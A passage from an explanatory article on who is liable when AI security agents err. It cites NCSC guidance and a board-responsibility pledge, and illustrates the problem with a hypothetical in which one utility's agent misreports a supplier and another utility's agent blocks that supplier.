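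The last missing condition is agreement on who is liable for an agent's mistakes. According to DIGIT, the NCSC's interim guidance on agents tells organisations to name the people or groups responsible for what an agent does. On the day it published the Cyber Shield plan, the government launched a voluntary pledge, with 60 founding signatories, to make cybersecurity a board responsibility. The guidance and the pledge help establish who is accountable for an agent that one company runs on its own network.

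Responsibility is much less clear when agents act on each other's information. Suppose an electricity company's agent wrongly reports a supplier's address as hostile, a national system passes the report on, and a water company's agent blocks the supplier during a pump failure. The electricity company made the error, the national system spread it, and the water company had authorised its agent to act on such reports. Cyber Shield would keep agents under their owners' control but let government bodies and regulators set some of their limits, so the water company could have to pay for an action it had only partly chosen. Until contracts or laws divide that risk, a cautious operator has good reason to let its agent receive warnings but leave the decision to block to an engineer.
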